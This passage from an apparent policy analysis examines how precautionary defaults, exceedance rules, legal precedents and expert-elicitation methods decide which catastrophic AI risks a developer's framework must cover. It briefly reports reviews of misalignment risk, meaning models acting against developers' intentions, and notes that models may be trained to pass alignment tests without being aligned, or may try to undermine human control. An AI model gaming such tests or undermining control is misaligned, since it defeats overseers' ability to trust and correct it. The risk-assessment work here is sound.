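"Cannot be ruled out" has no fixed meaning until someone attaches a confidence level. If a developer may leave out a risk only when it is at least 95% confident that the toll would be 50 or fewer, it has to cover every risk with an exceedance probability above 5%. That is the upper-end rule under another name. Other confidence levels give other cut-offs:

| Confidence needed to rule out more than 50 casualties | Equivalent cut-off | Chemical release | Highest median the developer could leave out |
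|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Not covered | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | Covered | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | Covered | 5 |
| 99% | 1% | Covered | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | Covered | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0% | Covered | None |

The last column assumes the same spread as the chemical release. The analysts can be only 74% confident that the release would stay at or below 50, so any default that requires more than 74% confidence covers it. A default that requires 100% confidence covers everything, because a lognormal curve leaves some probability above 50 however low the median is. Only a physical limit, such as the size of the building, could rebut that default, and even then someone could suggest that the gas might drift outside.

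If the analysts have an estimate they trust, a default with a confidence level is the same as an exceedance rule. The default makes a difference when they have no estimate they trust, because it still gives an answer when an exceedance rule can't be applied.

Tests of a model's capabilities have the same problem. Suppose a developer asks novices to complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, and none of them succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. To rule out a success rate of p or more with confidence c, the developer therefore needs

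n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 failures in a row at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%. For a 1% success rate, the numbers are 299 and 459. No number of failures rules out every rate above zero, so a developer that claims to have ruled out a capability should give the success rate as well as the confidence level. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real attempts, but a determined attacker may be more patient than a volunteer.

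### Defaults about capabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers already use precautionary defaults, but they apply them to a model's capabilities. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 framework under SB 53, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as past a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. The framework gives no confidence level and describes the final decision as a holistic judgment.

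Under OpenAI's framework, a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI also treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and prompts may draw out more later. This makes the precautionary default hard to rebut, because a low score is useful only with some allowance for what the test missed.

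In February 2026, OpenAI applied this reasoning to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The company treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity under its separate Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't determined that the model could do so. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the threshold for help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for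 help with novel ones.

None of these decisions involves a casualty count. OpenAI's middle tier for weapons covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice with such help might injure three people or three thousand. Developers can test capabilities, which is one reason to use them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but also warns that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

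A default about capability can still change whether the law covers a risk. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can give real help with the chemical release. The annual chance of a release is 1% if it can and 0.1% if it can't, which gives a weighted average of 0.37%. Since 26% of releases exceed 50 casualties, the annual chance of exceeding the threshold is just under 0.1%. If the developer instead treats the model as having the capability, that chance rises to 0.26%. With a cut-off of 0.1% a year, the default means the law covers the release, even though the casualty estimate hasn't changed.

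OpenAI's document includes a version of the statutory threshold that leaves out serious injuries. Its definition of systemic risk gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 100 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's definition may still include such an attack, because it covers severe harm more generally.

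### A low best guess with weak evidence

Reviewers can think that a risk is probably low and that nobody has ruled out a high one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) took this position in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they described its report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

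These positions are consistent, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a reviewer is 85% sure that the annual chance of a catastrophic incident is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 15% chance that it is 1%. The best guess, 0.01%, is well below a cut-off of 0.1%. A default that covers the risk unless the reviewer is 95% confident it is below the cut-off would still apply, because the reviewer is only 85% confident. A rule that uses the mean probability would also cover the risk, because the mean is about 0.16%.

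According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the main reason to believe the risk was low was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. A developer that rebuts a default by showing that its model is too weak to do much harm has to make the case again for the next model, which may be more capable.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. That finding is enough to treat the models as past the threshold under a default that requires the developer to rule out a crossing, but not under a rule that follows the more probable answer.

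Applying a 95% standard to such reports would also require numerical probabilities. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment consists of claims that some things are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 10% and another 1%, and the standard would treat these readings differently.

A high standard of proof may be impossible to meet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. If Cotra is right, no developer can rebut a demanding default for loss of control, and the risk stays in every framework indefinitely. That seems acceptable when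 the default requires developers to explain how they manage the risk, but requiring them to rebut it before releasing a model would be much harder to defend.

A regulator that adopted a precautionary default would also need the right to see the evidence offered to rebut it, or the default would amount to a request for assurances. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can read METR's conclusions but can't check how it weighed the evidence.

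### Worst-case presumptions and endangered whales

The frontier AI laws contain no precautionary default, so a regulator that wanted one would have to read it into them. US courts have been wary of reading such defaults into statutes. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a default the fisheries agency had applied to the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 368 remained.

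The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species. The fisheries agency had to assess the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries, whose ropes can entangle right whales. It could trace two deaths or serious injuries from 2010 to 2018 to U.S. gear, but it could not trace most entanglements to any country, and it believed that most whale deaths go unseen. It resolved these uncertainties in the whale's favor and concluded that the two fisheries kill about 46 right whales a decade. It used worst-case values in its projections and admitted that the projections "very likely" overstated the chance of a declining population.

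The agency said that Congress required this approach, citing a sentence in a 1979 congressional report about giving species "the benefit of the doubt". The D.C. Circuit (2023) disagreed. It read "likely" as more likely than not, and held that the duty to use the best available data does not require the agency to use the most pessimistic data. The court added that when Congress wants precaution, it says so, as when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". The court vacated the agency's opinion for both fisheries.

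The court then set its own default, under which an agency must disregard any effect too uncertain for a reasoned prediction. Applying this default to AI would mean leaving out any AI-assisted attack that nobody can estimate. The court based the default on a regulation that counts only effects "reasonably certain to occur", but the AI laws have no such phrase. Even so, one side has to lose when the evidence is inconclusive, and without a precautionary default it is usually the side seeking protection.

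Lawyers disagree about whether the decision was good. *Turning Tides*, a comment in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, describes it as restricting the agency's ability to protect endangered species. Greenberg Traurig reads it broadly, as making a precautionary principle generally improper unless a statute expressly provides for one.

On that broad reading, a federal regulator under the FRONTIER Act would take a legal risk by presuming that every uncertain harm exceeds 50 casualties. The risk grew in 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. A New York regulator would be in a somewhat different position, because state courts interpret state law and don't have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

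The wording of the AI laws also limits the comparison. The whale case depended on the word "likely", which the laws' definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include. A risk can be material without being likely, so a regulator doesn't need worst-case values to cover improbable harms. It can use the analysts' best estimate and define how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as material.

### Significant risk in the Benzene case

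The Supreme Court addressed the burden of proof in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but there was little direct evidence about exposures near 10 parts per million. Under its general policy for carcinogens, OSHA presumed that no level is safe and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. In effect, industry had to prove that a safe level existed.

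The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that OSHA had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the existing limit, and that the agency could not make industry prove the opposite.

The requirement to show a significant risk leaves room for precaution, because a significant risk can be a small one. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. He also allowed OSHA to err on the side of overprotection by using conservative assumptions to interpret data on carcinogens, if reputable scientific opinion supported those assumptions. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million after all, this time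 with a numerical risk assessment.

For the chemical release, the Benzene case would require a regulator to show that there is probably a material risk of more than 50 casualties. It wouldn't have to show that the release would probably cause that many. The analysts' figure of 0.26% a year is larger than Stevens's one in a thousand, though his figure wasn't an annual risk. If good evidence supported two curves, the regulator could choose the one with the longer tail. It couldn't choose a curve that no expert would defend, or skip the evidence and tell the developer to prove that the release was harmless.

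The whale decision gives agencies less room for caution. It rejected a general practice of choosing the more pessimistic value from a plausible range, which looks much like the conservative assumptions Stevens allowed. The statutes may explain some of the difference, since one protects workers from significant risks and the other requires a judgment about what is likely. A regulator that wanted to satisfy both precedents would justify each cautious assumption separately instead of relying on a blanket presumption.

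### Worst-case analysis in environmental review

The federal government once had an explicit worst-case rule. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality adopted regulations that covered cases where an agency couldn't get essential information about a project's harms, or could get it only at exorbitant cost. If the agency went ahead anyway, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was. In 1983 an appeals court applied the rule to a proposed oil port in Texas and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyze the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay.

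The Council on Environmental Quality used to require federal agencies to analyze the worst case when information was missing. But an agency with no information could always imagine something worse, and the council withdrew the rule in 1986 because it had come to believe that the rule encouraged endless speculation. The replacement still required agencies to discuss catastrophic effects with a low probability, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not pure conjecture. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the National Environmental Policy Act itself doesn't require a worst-case analysis. The council rescinded all its regulations under the act in 2025.

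The 1986 version is a good model for a regulator that wants AI developers to consider extreme outcomes. The rule required disclosure, as the duty to publish a framework mostly does, so agencies had to describe a catastrophe but did not have to assume that it would happen. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to report what the chemical release would do in a crowded building, with the evidence and an estimated probability, and leave the classification to a separate rule.

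### Developers that choose a default for themselves

These decisions don't stop a developer from being more cautious than the law requires. They limit what agencies may impose on others, whereas a developer that covers an unlikely risk bears most of the cost itself.

In the whale case, the fisheries agency built its caution into its estimates and ended up publishing projections that it considered probably wrong. A developer can avoid this by keeping the estimate and the default separate. For the chemical release, it would publish the median of 20 and the 26% chance of exceeding 50, then explain that it treats a release as covered if that chance is above 5%. Readers could then see how much of the result comes from evidence and how much from caution. A developer that announced only a toll of 200 would hide this, and might also violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements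 about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a default written into a framework is binding until the developer amends it. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other laws, and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which may go further than the law requires. A default that appeared only in the voluntary policy would be easier to drop.

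*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists objections from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Calvin also objects that the third version of the voluntary policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. That commitment was a precautionary default with a severe consequence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

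### Whether precaution forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more basic objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong precautionary principle, people must not take an action until someone shows that it is safe. But refusing to act has risks too. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe may let patients who needed it die. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that the principle, applied consistently, forbids the action, the alternative and doing nothing, so it gives no guidance. People don't notice because they look at only some of the risks.

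The D.C. Circuit made the same point about the whales, writing that worst-case scenarios "lie on all sides". It imagined one in which new fishing gear fails, the fisheries close permanently and thousands of people lose their jobs. A presumption in favor of one protected species can also endanger another that it eats or competes with.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting where the principle applies. He borrowed three conditions that John Rawls had used to explain when it is rational to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Decision makers must have little reason to trust any probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face outcomes they can't accept under the other options. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. With these limits, the principle doesn't apply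 to most choices and rarely rules out every option. Sunstein accepts a similar principle against catastrophe for cases where people can't assign probabilities, provided that they also consider what the precautions cost.

If the developer trusts its analysts' curve, the chemical release doesn't meet Gardiner's first condition, and the developer can use an exceedance rule. The conditions better fit a new kind of attack for which a toll in the thousands is realistic and nobody can defend a probability estimate. Leaving that attack out would save the developer some staff time, but that gain is small compared with the possible loss.

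Sunstein's objection is also weaker against a default that only classifies risks. Covering a risk doesn't ban the model, so the default can't forbid every option the way a ban on unproven technology might. Like the upper-end rule, it can still backfire by producing a list of scenarios too long for a safety team to study properly.

Gardiner's version shortens that list only if someone defines "realistic", which can otherwise be as vague as "cannot be ruled out". The 1986 environmental rule suggests a workable test, because evidence can support a mechanism even when it can't support a probability estimate. For a new kind of attack, a developer could ask for a written account of how the attack would work, with evidence that the model can provide its part and that each later step is physically possible. An attack that passed this test would go into the framework unless further work ruled out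 more than 50 casualties at a stated confidence level.

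## When the probability distribution itself is disputed

So far, every rule has been applied to a probability distribution that the developer trusts. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted chemical releases from which to estimate that distribution, so analysts have to build it from expert judgment. Two developers could adopt the same rule and the same cut-off and still classify the release differently because they asked different experts or combined the answers differently.

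### How SaferAI builds a distribution

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed method in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

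The analysts start with a scenario, such as a criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware. They split it into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They break down the chance of success by the steps an attacker has to complete. They estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, and a specialist checks the numbers. To test this check, the analysts gave one reviewer false values for three of twelve probabilities, and he disputed all three.

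Next, experts estimate each factor again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability, defined by the hardest task it can solve on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and answered again, a procedure based on the Delphi method.

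That was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI simulated experts by prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented professional profiles. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

Finally, the analysts fit a curve to each answer and combine the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the run's result reflects it.

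The choice of curve can decide the verdict. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

Suppose an expert gives 2, 20 and 200 casualties for the chemical release. An analyst who treats 2 and 200 as absolute limits gets a PERT mean of 47 and an exceedance probability of about 40%. The lognormal curve, which treats 20 as the median and the other two numbers as the 5th and 95th percentiles, gives 53 and 26%. The mean rule covers the release only under the lognormal curve, and an exceedance rule with a 30% cut-off covers it only under PERT. (SaferAI doesn't treat the experts' limits as absolute. It adjusts the ends of the curve to match their stated confidence.)

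SaferAI's results can't be used directly in a test under the AI laws because they are expected damage per year from all attacks of one kind. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach handles rare, very large losses badly, and that decision makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount. To get that probability for a single incident, analysts would also have to model that variation. The team also advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

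### How far apart the estimates are

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, so using the human panel would affect the result far more under the mean rule than under the median rule. Murray and colleagues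 think their simulated experts may underestimate total risk, and eight of their nine scenarios depend on those experts.

Human panels can disagree with each other just as badly. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran the ransomware study and an earlier SaferAI study with simulated panels. Two human panels in the earlier study had estimated the chance that attackers could develop a piece of malware with an AI model's help, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5 points, and one simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8.

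In the ransomware study, the choice of language model also affected the answers more than the choice of profile did, so five profiles on one model are a poor substitute for five independent experts. First-round answers differed by 2.4 points between profiles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same profile. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

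One large gap came from a misunderstanding. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from about $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, although the question was about the size of a payment when a victim pays. The same confusion of conditional and unconditional figures can change the verdict on the chemical release. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

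Forecasts also differ for harms close to the statutory threshold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, collected estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and 35% among the public.

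Estimates can also go out of date before anyone uses them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which the median respondent didn't expect until after 2030. The researchers then tested existing models and found that they already matched such a team.

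### Intervals that are too narrow

Experts also tend to be too sure of their estimates. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, about the technology industry and the university. Each group gave narrower intervals on its own subject, with midpoints closer to the truth. The two effects canceled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices.

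SaferAI's four-part question reduces experts' overconfidence but does not eliminate it. In an experiment quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, experts who answered in that format gave 80% intervals that contained the truth 68.1% of the time.

Language models are no better. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that several models' 99% intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time on average. A statistical adjustment raised this to 99%, but it requires questions with known answers, which aren't available for AI-assisted attacks. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to predict benchmark scores, and the panelists' ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases.

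For the chemical release, correcting for overconfidence changes some figures far more than others. The next table keeps the median at 20 and widens the lognormal curve in two steps. The first applies the shortfall from the four-part experiment, and the second widens the curve until the range from 2 to 200 has only a 50% chance of containing the true value.

| How the range from 2 to 200 is treated | Chance of more than 50 casualties | 95th percentile | Mean |
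|---|---|---|---|
| As a true 90% interval | 26% | 200 | 53 |
| Widened by the four-part shortfall | 31% | 390 | 101 |
| As a 50% interval | 39% | 5,500 | 6,800 |

The exceedance probability rises by half, while the mean becomes more than a hundred times larger, which is more people than most buildings could hold. An exceedance rule is therefore much less sensitive to overconfidence than the mean rule, at least when the threshold is not far above the median.

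A developer can't simply apply a standard correction, because overconfidence varies. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analyzed about 5,000 intervals that experts gave for questions with known answers, and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert gives the chemical release a 2% chance of exceeding 50 casualties and another gives it 60%. The plain average is 31%. An analyst could instead average the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The experts' odds are 0.0204 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is

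√(0.0204 × 1.5) ≈ 0.175

The geometric mean of the odds, 0.175, converts to a probability of 0.175 / 1.175, or about 15%. With a 20% cut-off, the release is covered under the plain average but not under the geometric mean of odds.

The plain average is right if one of the two experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one. SaferAI's simulation, which picks experts at random, also produces this average. The geometric mean gives more weight to very confident answers. If the first expert said 0.01% instead of 2%, the plain average would barely move, from 31% to 30%, but the geometric mean would drop to 1.2%. That drop is reasonable if the expert knows something decisive, but overconfidence is common, and the geometric mean would let one overconfident skeptic remove a risk from the framework.

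Averaging the experts' percentiles is a worse mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of intervals from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Their average runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either interval and overlaps neither. If one expert expected 5 to 15 casualties and the other 65 to 75, the averaged interval would be 35 to 45. Even the upper-end rule would then leave the release out, although one expert is almost certain that the toll would exceed 50. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a probability of about 50% that the toll would exceed 50.

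In a real case from the same paper, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The actual number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200.

An analyst can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that did this, with 530 experts and 580 questions. For about three-quarters of the experts, the mismatch between their stated probabilities and the true answers was too large to attribute to chance at the usual 5% level. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies when tested on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights.

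But this method can make the result depend on very few experts. In simulations with eight experts, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that optimized weights went almost entirely to one or two of them. Cooke and colleagues report that in a study of ice sheets, seven experts' weights varied between 0 and 100% depending on which test questions the analysts used. For the chemical release, a similar change in weights could move the pooled estimate from 2% to 60%.

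### When only a range of probabilities is defensible

Analysts may decide that no pooling method is justified and that they can defend only a range, such as an exceedance probability between 5% and 40%. The dispute then affects the decision only if the cut-off falls inside that range, in which case they need a further rule.

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 3, which puts the cut-off at 25%. If p is the probability that the release meets the threshold, covering the release has an expected loss of 1 − p, and leaving it out has an expected loss of 3p. An option's regret is its expected loss minus that of the better option at the same p.

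| Option | Cost at 5% | Cost at 40% | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Leave out | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The worst-case rule picks the option whose highest cost is lowest. Economists call it maxmin because they usually state it in terms of payoffs. It covers the release, because the highest cost is 0.95 with the release covered and 1.20 with it left out. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose highest regret is lowest. It leaves the release out, because the highest regret is then 0.60, compared with 0.80 if the release is covered.

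The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest costs. With equal weights, the average is 0.775 for covering the release and 0.675 for leaving it out, so the rule leaves it out. The rule covers the release only if the weight on the highest cost is above 64%. The evidence doesn't determine that weight, which measures how pessimistic the developer wants to be.

With only these two options, minimax regret amounts to comparing the middle of the range, 22.5%, with the cut-off. The worst-case rule is less cautious than its name suggests, because it also uses the worst case for covering, in which the safeguards are probably unnecessary. If the loss from a miss were 2 units, the rule would leave the release out (a worst-case expected loss of 0.80, against 0.95 for covering it), even though the top of the range, 40%, would be above the new cut-off of 33%. A precautionary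 default that compared the top of the range with the cut-off would cover it.

The rules stop disagreeing as misses become worse relative to false alarms. With equal Hurwicz weights, all three rules treat the release as covered once a miss is about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the Hurwicz rule treats the release as covered with any weight above about 5% on the worst case.

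Murray and colleagues considered methods that work with ranges of probability but didn't adopt them, partly because they can require a lot of computation. That is a concern for a model with dozens of linked steps, but not for a final decision between two options.

### Whether these risks have probabilities at all

Some researchers doubt that even a range makes sense. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that with frontier AI, people can't even complete the list, because nobody has imagined some of the possible harms. Probabilities have to be spread over a defined set of outcomes, so a missing outcome undermines the whole calculation. Past incidents don't solve this, because the worst event so far is a poor guide to the worst that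 could happen.

SaferAI replies that numbers are useful even when they are wrong. If experts publish their figures, others can find the exact step on which they disagree. Observers can also see when a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage has failed, which they can't do with a forecast of a "significant" rise. A developer that refuses to give a number still makes an implicit judgment about the probability when it decides. If it considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and leaves the release out, it is acting as though the exceedance probability were below 10%. Identifying that implied probability lets others ask what supports it, though it is still a guess rather than evidence.

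Carpenter and colleagues also favor numerical estimates. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and losses of each. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The government describes the attack, so the insurers estimate only the losses, which is the easier half of the problem.

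The objection about unimagined events applies more strongly to an estimate of total AI risk than to the classification of a particular scenario. The laws cover only "foreseeable" risks, and a developer could hardly foresee an attack that nobody has thought of. Knight's problem still applies to attacks that people can describe, such as the chemical release. For those attacks, a wide range of probabilities reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

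### What it is worth to find out

Before paying for more research, a developer can calculate the most it could be worth. In the earlier example, the exceedance probability is 26% and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, covering the release now has an expected harm of 74% × 1 = 0.74 units, and leaving it out has an expected harm of 26% × 9 = 2.34 units. The developer should therefore cover the release while any research continues.

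Knowing for certain whether a release would cause more than 50 casualties would prevent either mistake and save the developer 0.74 units. A study can therefore be worth at most that much, or $740,000 if a false alarm costs $1 million.

Real studies are worth less, because the toll depends partly on chance. Suppose the 26% reflects a 60% chance that the true exceedance probability is 40% and a 40% chance that it is 5%, and a study could settle which is right. If the answer is 40%, the developer covers the release at an expected cost of 0.60. If it is 5%, the developer leaves it out at an expected cost of 0.45. The average is

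0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.54

The study saves 0.74 − 0.54 = 0.20 units, or $200,000. A study that could only move the estimate to 15% or 40% would be worth nothing for this decision, because both figures are above the 10% cut-off.

Murray and colleagues recommend putting effort into the assessments that could change the uncertainty about a risk the most. For classification, however, the best study is the one most likely to move the estimate across the threshold, even if another study would narrow the interval more.

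### Choosing the method after seeing the numbers

Because so many methods are defensible, a developer that wants a particular verdict can often get it without falsifying anything. Given estimates of 2% and 60%, it could see that the plain average is above its 20% cut-off and decide that the geometric mean of odds, which is below it, is more rigorous. It could also change the interval. If further study had narrowed the 90% interval for the chemical release to between 6 and 63 casualties, the upper end would still be above 50. An 80% interval from the same curve has an upper end of 49, so the developer could drop the release by switching to that interval.

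Simulated experts make it easier for a developer to publish only the results it likes. Human experts would notice if a developer convened them repeatedly, but a language model can answer the same questions hundreds of times overnight, under different profiles and prompts. Banning reruns would still be a mistake, because being able to rerun a study also let Lorenz and Fritz find and fix the ambiguous ransom question.

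A developer can prevent most of this by fixing its method in a plan before it collects any estimates. The plan would need to specify the exact question, how the developer will choose the experts or language models, the number of runs, the type of curve, the interval, the pooling method, the decision rule and the cut-off. The plan would be binding if the developer wrote it into its framework, as a precautionary default would be. The developer could still choose a lenient method in advance, but it would have to apply that method to every risk, including ones whose estimates it hadn't seen.

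Publishing each expert's answers, without names if necessary, would let outsiders try other methods and see whether the verdict changes. When the developer finds a real flaw, such as a question that experts misread, it can correct the flaw and publish both the original and corrected results.

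## Which risks each rule brings into a frontier AI framework

A developer has to apply its decision rule to a list of risks, such as the six invented scenarios below. Scenario A is the chemical release in a public building used as the example so far. C and D are also chemical releases, C in a small theater whose audience size the analysts know well and D in a subway station. B is the release of a homemade pathogen, which would probably harm few people but could spread. In E, an AI agent carries out a cyberattack on a logistics company, and in F, an AI agent steals from a company's accounts.

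All six estimates are lognormal and describe conditional severity. The spread of each curve comes from the median and the upper end of the interval.

| Scenario | Median (90% interval) | Mean | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Median rule | Mean rule | 10% cut-off | Upper end | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chemical, public building | 20 (2–200) | 53 | 26% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
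| B. Pathogen | 5 (0.05–500) | 252 | 21% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C. Chemical, theater | 40 (30–53) | 41 | 9.6% | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| D. Chemical, subway station | 60 (15–240) | 86 | 59% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E. Cyberattack | $200 million ($20 million–$2 billion) | $533 million | 12.5% | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| F. Theft | $50 million ($10–250 million) | $81 million | 0.1% | No | No | No | No | No |
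| Risks covered | | | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

A precautionary default that requires 99.9% confidence would cover all six, including the theft, whose chance of exceeding $1 billion is 0.11%.

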